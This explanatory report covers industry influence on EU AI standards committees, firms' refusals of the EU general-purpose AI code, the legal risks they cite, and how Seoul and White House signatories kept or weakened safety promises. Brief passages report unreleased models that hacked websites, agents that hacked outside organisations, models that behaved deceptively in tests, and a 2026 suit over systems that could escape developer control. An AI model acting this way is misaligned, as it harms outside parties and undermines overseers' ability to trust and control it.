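Corporate Europe Observatory heard similar accounts when it interviewed more than ten people. One expert recalled hearing members from seven countries give nearly the same opinion, then learning that "they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, saw an expert defend a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company. These accounts are specific and consistent, but they come mostly from one side, because the critics the Observatory named worked for consumer, trade union and civil liberties groups, which compete with companies for influence on the same texts.

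Mélanie Gornet's doctoral research on the standards committee JTC 21, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), found that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and civil society experts are often frustrated because they lack time and money. In interviews for Gornet and Herman's *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), the committee's experts agreed that there was a general shortage of people able to do the work, and they saw the process as a diplomatic arena with economic stakes.

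Gornet also suggests that standards can be weak without lobbying, because committees avoid hard choices about values by keeping the text general. The main standard for the AI Act may therefore largely repeat existing principles. A vague standard is cheap for companies to meet whether or not they asked for it, so it is risky to infer corporate influence from a weak text.

Karen Yeung, a professor at the University of Birmingham, and the consultant Patricia Shaw have taken part in the European process. They accept that standards bodies are good at making products work together and at basic health and safety. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises their argument that the same process fails where companies' interests conflict with the rights of people affected by a product. For such products they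 want the European Commission to run the drafting itself and issue "common specifications". They criticise the design of the process but don't measure how often companies get their way. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards fell short.

### Why industry has so many seats

Companies might fill these committees for reasons other than influence. The Commission stresses expertise, since engineers who build AI systems know which tests are possible. The shortage of experts that Gornet and Herman describe supports this explanation. Expertise can also explain why a company sends several people, since JTC 21 has five working groups and several dozen work items. It does not explain why a company also places staff on the French, British and Irish committees, because the same engineers could supply their knowledge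 from one country.

Money and time explain who is absent from AI standards committees better than they explain who attends. Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel bills. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process, and someone from a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and environmental interests. On average, the consumer body receives €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000 for work on all standards, not only those on AI.

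These organisations still have some power. Small Business Standards, the body for small firms, convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. Newcomers can also slow the work down. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that people who attended irregularly reopened questions the group had almost settled.

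Customer demand for certification is a weaker explanation of why firms join these committees. Roberts and Ziosi cite Anthropic and Infosys as early users of ISO/IEC 42001, but their interviewees said that few companies adopt international AI standards. In some industries a few dominant buyers can insist on a certificate, but buyers of general-purpose AI are spread across the economy. A firm can also get certified without helping to write the standard, so demand for certificates does not give it a reason to join the drafting.

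Companies may also attend mainly to listen. A firm that sees drafts two years early can adapt its products before competitors do, even if it never changes a word of the standard. Firms seeking information and firms seeking influence would both be expected to join early and stay for years, so attendance lists cannot distinguish them. The minutes and the comments on successive drafts could, because they would show who proposed what and whether the group accepted it. Committee members can read the minutes, but the public cannot.

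The other three theoretical explanations fit the committees poorly. A seat adds little liability exposure because the company signs nothing. Confidentiality limits the reputational benefit, although companies get some publicity from hosting and sponsoring meetings. In February 2024 Microsoft and Ireland's standards body hosted a plenary meeting at Microsoft's Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission pointed out that the national body picks the venue and that the next plenary after Dublin took place at a university in Bath.

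Pressure from home governments is also hard to detect. American companies take part through European countries' delegations, and Microsoft staff regularly lead at least three of them, including Ireland's. A delegation's leader has to present the national committee's agreed position but can choose how strongly to argue for it. Nobody in these accounts describes the US government asking companies to attend or to stay away.

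### The missing frontier developers

Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely missing from standards work, although these companies are among those with the most at stake in AI rules. Corporate Europe Observatory names Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google, Intel, Oracle, Qualcomm and Huawei among the companies with people on JTC 21, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral. It found Meta on the British national committee. Its researchers identified at most about 70% of the members and did not name every company, so one of the missing developers may have had someone there.

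The interviewees said that newer AI developers have no tradition of standards work and little reason to learn it. One company's chatbot does not need to work with another's, whereas phones and networks cannot connect without shared standards. Newer developers put their effort into faster bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose published guidance can serve much the same purpose as a standard.

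European law gives developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic another reason to stay off standards committees. The standards that the Commission requested from JTC 21 cover high-risk systems, such as software used in education, employment or critical infrastructure. General-purpose models, the two companies' main product, fall under a separate code of practice. When drafting of the code began in 2024, the EU's AI Office held workshops for model providers with the people chairing the work, which other groups could not attend. It would make sense for a developer with a small policy team to assign it to the code rather than the standards.

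This looks like venue choice, where each company goes wherever the text that affects it most is still open to change. But a company with too few staff would do the same, regardless of its goals. Google and Microsoft also build frontier models, but they have long sold cloud services and business software to customers in regulated industries, and they take part in the committees. The two explanations predict different behavior if European committees start work on standards for general-purpose models. A developer that wants influence should send people early, while one that is merely short of staff or unfamiliar with the process should still be absent.

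## Refusals and the legal risks firms cite

Firms that stay out of a scheme rarely say why. The best-documented exception is Meta, which declined in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (models like those behind ChatGPT and Claude), citing "legal uncertainties".

The EU code is an imperfect substitute for a multilateral text, because the EU is a regional bloc and the code is backed by a binding law, the AI Act. A firm that refuses the code must still obey the Act or risk a fine from the European Commission, whereas a firm that ignores UNESCO's agreement has no obligations to UNESCO. Meta was mostly deciding how to prove that it complies with the Act, and only partly whether to accept new duties.

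### What the code asks and who signed

Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters are for every provider of general-purpose models. Under the transparency chapter, a company documents each model on a standard form. Under the copyright chapter, it commits to a policy for respecting EU copyright law when it collects training data. The safety and security chapter is only for the few companies with the most advanced models. They write a safety framework, assess and reduce large-scale risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on these models.

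The EU code's safety chapter covers much of the same ground as the Seoul commitments, which Meta signed. Under the EU code, though, a regulator that can impose fines reads a company's safety framework.

About 26 companies were on the first list of signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 1 August 2025 (Kroet, 2025). In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 besides xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. By September 2026 the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 besides xAI, as eight small organisations had dropped off and one had joined. No large developer has left. The Commission did not say why the eight dropped off, and some of them may never have made a general-purpose model.

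Eight of the 20 companies that signed in Seoul have signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Besides Meta, the companies that have not signed include Nvidia and every Seoul signatory from South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Unlike Meta, they have given no prominent explanation, and some may sell too little in Europe for the code to matter to them.

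Mistral and the Italian developer Domyn, formerly iGenius, have not answered the Hiroshima questionnaire but did sign the EU code, which is longer and riskier to break. The most likely reason is that the code, unlike the questionnaire, helps them comply with a law they have to follow anyway.

### What the firms said

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. He cited legal uncertainties and objected that some measures went far beyond the AI Act, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported. Kaplan began by claiming that Europe was on the wrong path on AI. He also warned of slower AI progress in Europe and harm to European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. He did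 not name the clauses that Meta found uncertain.

xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, said in a post on X that it supported the safety chapter but considered the copyright chapter an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It now has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Several companies that signed had similar complaints. In a post on 30 July 2025 announcing that Google would sign, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, wrote that the code and the Act risked slowing AI in Europe. He singled out departures from EU copyright law and requirements that could expose trade secrets. Mistral also signed, after joining other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, which the Commission refused. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in July that the company would probably sign but needed to read the documents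 first, according to a Reuters report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

The American government disliked the code. According to Bertuzzi (2025), *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed anyway. If they had chosen out of fear of their home government, at least some of them would probably have refused, as Meta did.

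### Kasky v. Nike

Companies' lawyers have good reason to worry about voluntary statements, in large part because of one Californian case. In 1996 and 1997 journalists and campaigners accused Nike of using Asian contractors that underpaid, overworked and abused their factory workers. Nike responded with press releases and letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletics directors. It said the workers earned double the local minimum wage on average, got free meals and health care, and worked in factories that obeyed local health and safety law. It also bought newspaper advertisements to publicise a favourable report it had commissioned from Andrew Young, a former US ambassador to the UN.

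In November 1997 someone leaked an audit of a Vietnamese factory that the accounting firm Ernst & Young had done for Nike. The auditors had found that workers were exposed to toxic chemicals above the legal limit and that breathing problems were widespread. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike the next year.

Kasky sued under two California statutes, the Unfair Competition Law and the False Advertising Law. At the time, the Unfair Competition Law let anyone sue on the public's behalf without having lost anything. A plaintiff had to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company meant to deceive or that anyone had relied on the statement. Kasky asked the court to make Nike give up money it had gained and run a campaign to correct its statements. He did not ask for damages, which the statute does not allow a private plaintiff to recover.

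Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate about globalisation, and that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protected what it said. American law protects political speech even when the speaker gets facts wrong in good faith, but it does not protect false or misleading commercial speech. The courts therefore had to decide which kind of speech Nike's statements were, and two lower courts sided with Nike.

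The California Supreme Court reversed the lower courts in Kasky v. Nike in May 2002, by four votes to three. It held that Nike's statements were commercial speech, even though they also concerned a matter of public debate, because of who was speaking, to whom, and about what. Nike sold shoes, its audience included customers (universities buy a great deal of sports equipment), and the statements were factual claims about its own operations. The dissenting judges objected that Nike's critics kept full free-speech protection while Nike had to defend every factual claim in court.

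The court did not decide whether Nike had lied. The US Supreme Court took the case, heard argument in April 2003, and dismissed it that June without ruling. The parties settled in September 2003, before any trial on the facts. Nike agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a factory-monitoring group it already belonged to.

The case alarmed other firms because of the precedent, not the sum, which was about 0.014% of Nike's annual sales. A plaintiff who had lost nothing could now sue any company that sold in California over a press release about its labour or environmental practices. Nike withheld its next corporate responsibility report and did not publish another until 2005. Lawyers later cited the case to explain why American firms were reluctant to join the UN Global Compact.

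The risk fell in November 2004, when California's voters passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to people who have lost money or property because of the practice they complain about. Someone in Kasky's position could no longer bring the case. Legal advice based on Kasky alone is therefore out of date, but companies can't ignore the case, because its ruling on commercial speech still stands and public prosecutors don't have to show a loss.

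### Other routes from a promise to a claim

American federal law allows a similar claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has done so over a transatlantic pledge. Under the Safe Harbor arrangement of 2000, American companies that promised to follow privacy principles accepted by the EU could bring Europeans' personal data to the United States. In 2011 the FTC accused Google and Facebook, as Meta was then called, of breaking that promise and other privacy commitments. Both settled and accepted 20 years of oversight. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating its settlement.

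Safe Harbor is the closest precedent for an AI pledge that an American agency might enforce. The scheme relied on the FTC to punish companies that broke their promises, yet more than 4,000 had joined by the time the EU's top court struck it down in 2015. They knew the risk and accepted it because they wanted data from the EU.

A pledge can also serve as evidence of how careful a company should have been. In a negligence case, American juries can usually hear that a firm broke its own safety rules, although that alone does not prove negligence. If a firm promised in Seoul to withhold a model above a certain risk and then released it, an injured person's lawyer could cite the promise. No court seems to have tested how much weight the Seoul text would carry.

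Staying out would not fully protect a firm from this kind of claim, because courts also consider what is reasonable for an industry. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tugs had none, but the judges thought a careful owner would have bought them. If 20 developers promise to test for a danger, a plaintiff could cite their promise against a developer that didn't sign.

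For companies with investors, a pledge may count as a securities disclosure. Courts generally excuse vague language. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's ethics code, shareholders sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that the code expressed hopes and made no factual claim. Precise language carries more legal risk. The Brazilian mining company Vale had told investors in sustainability reports that it followed the strictest international practices on dam safety. After one of its dams collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people, the US securities regulator sued, and Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million. These cases support the idea that a company worried about lawsuits will accept general texts and avoid precise ones.

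Finally, a joint promise by competitors can look like a cartel agreement. In September 2026 four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google under antitrust law. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is public statements by the companies' leaders. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and the leaders of the other three agreed the same day, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs say they do not object to one company slowing down by itself.

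Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not have to wait for one. Opponents of climate alliances among banks and insurers have made similar antitrust claims. Signing the multilateral AI texts carries less of this risk, because none calls for companies to limit output jointly, and the Seoul signatories each set their own thresholds.

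### How signing can lower the risk

Signing the EU code is meant to reduce a firm's legal risk. According to the Commission, signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved it another way. The Commission also said in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that, for signatories, it would focus enforcement on whether they follow the code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act requires the Commission to consider commitments made under a code when it sets a fine.

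The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, so its maximum fine would have been almost $5 billion. If signing the code had lowered the chance of that fine by one percentage point, it would have been worth about $49 million to Meta. To justify refusing on legal grounds, Meta would have to expect the code to create costs or claims that outweigh the protection it gives.

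The protection has limits, which partly supports Meta's complaint. Following the code is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act. The code's wording is also open to interpretation. In October 2026, more than a year after publishing the code, the Commission published a legal study on how to interpret one of the code's commitments, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The study concentrates on a measure requiring companies to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk, because that measure most needed clarification.

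The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and they apply whether or not a provider has signed the code. Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. On this account the code is close to a standard for everyone, and a company that refuses to sign has to work out its own equivalent, which should make refusing more uncertain than signing.

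Firms that sign still face scrutiny. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a report that the AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about AI agents that hacked outside organisations. Draft EU rules on fines would apply equally to Google and Meta. Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026) explains that six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five-year limit on imposing a fine, up to a total of ten years.

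### The American cases of 2026

Two legal actions in late 2026 show where large developers' legal risk currently comes from. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The inquiry began that summer after a series of cases in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

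On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, on the day the company was presenting its share sale to investors. Anthropic told the investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

No account of the subpoenas mentions a promise to an international body, but the FTC has not published them. A request for marketing material and documents on safeguards could well cover what a company said in Seoul or wrote to the OECD. If investigators found that the company's conduct didn't match those statements, they could treat the mismatch as deception, as the FTC did over Safe Harbor. So far, the incidents and what companies told their customers seem to be driving the inquiry.

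A pledge to their own government didn't protect the companies. Executives from Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed the non-binding White House accord on 29 September, according to Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). News of the FTC inquiry came the next day.

The other action is a civil suit that Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The plaintiffs rely on the Unfair Competition Law, the statute Kasky used, and ask the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny, they call five practices unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and releasing systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack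 other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control. They also allege a public nuisance. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

Breaking a voluntary promise is not among the five. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a case based on security incidents and the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could destroy humanity, and Mark Zuckerberg's remarks about keeping control of superintelligence.

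They also quote Anthropic's amended filing for its share sale, dated two days before the suit. In it, the company warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose its main risks, so the warning was part of a disclosure that no lawyer could have advised Anthropic to skip.

Kasky claimed that Nike's reassurances were false, whereas the nonprofits argue that the companies' warnings are true: "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." The lesson for a company would be to stop its executives from talking about catastrophe, which has little to do with whether it signs a declaration. The plaintiffs must also satisfy Proposition 64. In 2023 the California Supreme Court made that easier for organisations by ruling, in a case against the insurer Aetna, that staff time spent responding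 to an unlawful practice can count as a loss.

Eight states also sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. Curi reported that they accuse it of misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot is. Of the 2026 cases, this is the closest to Kasky's. It concerns what OpenAI told its own users, and companies make such statements whether or not they join a multilateral body.

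### Whether liability explains the refusals

If legal risk decided who signed, firms with similar exposure should have made similar choices. The table compares the largest developers.

| Firm | Seoul commitments | New Delhi commitments | EU code | FTC subpoena, October 2026 | California suit, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Yes | Defendant |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Yes | Defendant |
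| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | None confirmed | Defendant |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | None confirmed | Defendant |
| xAI | Signed | Unclear | Safety chapter only | None confirmed | Defendant, through SpaceX |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | None confirmed | Not sued |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | Signed | None confirmed | Not sued |

The California suit names Meta despite its refusal to sign the EU code, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which signed everything. The companies made these choices in 2025 and could not have known who would be sued in 2026.

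Google is the best comparison for Meta. In July 2025 both were very large American companies with a long history of EU fines and an FTC settlement over broken privacy promises. Authors had sued both over training data. Both had released some models whose weights anyone could download, which makes it harder to control how people use them. They also shared some objections. Only Google signed, so a general fear of liability cannot explain the difference. Meta's lawyers may have judged the same risk differently, as the decision rule allows, but nobody outside the company can check that.

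Meta's behaviour elsewhere gives some support to its stated reason. It signed the Seoul and New Delhi texts, which no regulator could enforce, and the non-binding White House accord, but refused the code, which a regulator could enforce. A firm worried about liability would act roughly this way, but so would a firm that simply dislikes regulators, especially European ones.

The wording of Kaplan's statement favours the second reading. He opens by criticising the direction of European policy and predicts harm to European companies and AI progress, neither of which is a legal risk to Meta. A company with a specific legal problem would normally name the clause, if only to get it changed. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) notes that Meta had earlier criticised the Commission's work on these rules for stifling innovation. Meta used both arguments, though citing "legal uncertainties"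 sounds more neutral to a regulator than calling the law a mistake.

xAI's choice fits a policy objection better still. The safety chapter is the most intrusive of the three, since it obliges a company to report serious incidents and explain its risk management to a regulator. A firm mainly afraid of liability would have started by refusing that chapter. xAI signed it and refused the other two. Elon Musk, who controls the company, had supported a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, so the company accepted the part that its owner already favoured. Copyright is a partial exception, because a promise about training data could help rights holders in court, and there the legal and political objections point the same way.

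If unclear wording keeps a company from signing, the company should become more willing to sign as the regulator explains the wording. The Commission has issued guidelines, set up a taskforce of signatories to settle how the code applies, and begun to publish legal interpretations of it. Meta was still not on the list of signatories in September 2026, 14 months after it refused to sign and a month after enforcement began. The embarrassment of reversing a public refusal may explain some of the delay.

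## What signatories did after signing

Club theory predicts that firms will be strongly tempted to sign a pledge that carries no penalties and then do nothing. To test this, researchers have to compare what firms promised with what they did. They have done so most thoroughly for a national pledge, the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from AI companies in 2023.

The White House pledge is a fair comparison for the multilateral ones because ten of its 16 signatories, including all seven from the first round, also signed in Seoul. In both cases firms promised risk testing and public reporting, and neither sponsor appointed anyone to check. The American government could regulate most of these firms and buy from them, so they had more reason to keep a promise to it than one to Britain and South Korea. But in Seoul they mainly promised one document by a fixed date, which is easier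 to deliver.

### The White House commitments

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from a phrase in the text. For example, the commitment on societal risks became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

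A company earned a point only if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of disagreement.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). No other firm scored above 53%. Apple was last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

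| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Half the firms make no such models and mostly got the points automatically |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do; five published safety evaluations |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower trust and safety teams |
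| Share information on risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government |
| Attack their own models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the text names |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No firm got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight firms scored zero |
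| Protect model weights from theft | 23% | At least ten firms scored zero |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The paper also gives 17% for this commitment. The discrepancy comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed results and zero in the text.

Firms did best at keeping promises that also helped sell their products. Every firm described what its models can do, which is close to advertising. Firms had less commercial reason to guard model weights, because doing so costs money and customers don't see it.

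Low scores don't always mean broken promises. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged firms to publish anything, so a company that protects its model weights well but says nothing about it scores zero on that commitment. Firms have good reason to keep those protections secret. Zeros for rewarding outsiders who report flaws probably do reflect real gaps, because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports.

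The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse. The firms judged themselves even more generously. Salesforce cited its reward programme for reporting security flaws as proof that it had kept its word, but did not say whether the programme covers its AI systems.

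The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 45%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. Membership directly earned points on at most two of the 30 questions, too few to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven signatories' practices were already closer to the text they signed. They could not test this because they scored each firm only once and did not score any firms that had not signed.

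### Who published a safety framework

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that ten of the original 16 had not met every part of the commitment. It gave six of them an F and gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows where all 20 signatories stood in December 2025.

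| What the firm had published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| A framework from before the Seoul summit, since updated | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| A framework written after the summit | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| A draft by the deadline, a full version six months later | xAI |
| Related documents only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

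Eight of the 20 had therefore not kept the simplest promise in the text. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that they include all three Chinese signatories. Six of the eight were among the original 16 signatories. Six firms also got an F in February, so these are probably the same ones. Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it signed the EU's code of practice, whose signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office.

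xAI was the clearest case of lateness. Its February draft consisted largely of placeholders. It set itself a new deadline of 10 May and missed that too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported.

Published frameworks also do not always make the promises that Seoul asked for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are much stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score is not in itself a breach, but two of the gaps concern commitments the firms signed. Signatories agreed to define intolerable risk, but no framework scored as much as 25% on stating a limit that outsiders could verify. They also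 agreed to hold back a model that exceeds the limit, but most frameworks state only that the firm "may consider" doing so or will act "as appropriate".

G42 scored 38% on governance, compared with 12% for Google DeepMind and 15% for Meta, although both build far more advanced models. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies outside the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious documents because they face less pressure to implement them.

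### Promises weakened or sidestepped

By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to the limits they had set, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist,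 said the company could not make promises alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Under the decision rule, Anthropic had far more to lose by keeping the promise than it did in 2023, and still little to lose by dropping it. Competitors that never made the promise were also free-riding on Anthropic's restraint. The Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and Anthropic published its reasons at length. But the text still includes the promise to hold back a model that exceeds the limit, and Anthropic is still a signatory.

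Stelling and colleagues found that the third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify releasing a model on the ground that competitors' models are almost as risky. That version also replaced three named oversight councils with an unnamed "appropriate governance function". The final version of xAI's framework changed "would" to "may" throughout and dropped the company's commitment to outside testing of its safeguards.

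Other firms kept their rules but argued that the rules did not apply. Gallagher describes three cases:

- xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and argued that the limit was not meant for coding models.
- In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cyber capability. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous, and that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.
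- Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think mode that month and pointed to safety evaluations of an earlier model. It published a new report a week later, with the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The Midas Project exists to find violations, and the companies dispute some of its findings. Nobody outside the companies has the authority to settle these disputes before a model is released.

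### What falling short cost

Google's handling of the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro drew the strongest public reaction. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one and published a six-page card three weeks later. The Seoul text calls for public reporting and disclosure of any outside testers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that Google had made similar promises to the White House and under the G7's Hiroshima code.

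In July a British MP asked the government for its assessment of Google's compliance. The minister, Feryal Clark, answered that signatories were expected "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest framework (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Clark mentioned no consequence, although Britain had co-sponsored the pledge. In August 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK (2025), accusing Google DeepMind of failing to honour its commitments. They wanted it to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable and name its outside testers. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, 2025).

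The criticism did not set an example that deterred others. That July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025).

The UK government's list of signatories shows no removals, whereas the UN Global Compact delists companies that fail to report. No customer or investor seems to have publicly left a company over a broken Seoul promise, though buyers could have chosen another supplier without saying why.

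Legal penalties now exist but are small. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher put Anthropic's annual revenue at close to $20 billion in spring 2026, so one maximum fine would equal less than half an hour's revenue.

Even so, the law seems to have affected what companies write. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document for it. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached. That fits the liability explanation, but Anthropic could also have produced the same two documents to keep an ambitious policy free to change as the company learns.

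### Signatories and firms that never signed

The Future of Life Institute graded nine developers in July 2026, using a panel of seven outside experts and a scale from 0 to 4.3. Seven of the nine developers had signed in Seoul.

| Developer | Signed in Seoul | Framework before Seoul | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.01 |
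| Meta | Yes | No | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | No | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | 0.33 |

Signatories averaged 1.45 and the two non-signatories 0.67, but much of the gap comes from the three leaders, which had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) explains that the governments drew on those frameworks when they wrote the commitments. Without those three, the signatories' average falls to 0.80, and the small remaining lead is partly due to graders giving some credit for signing.

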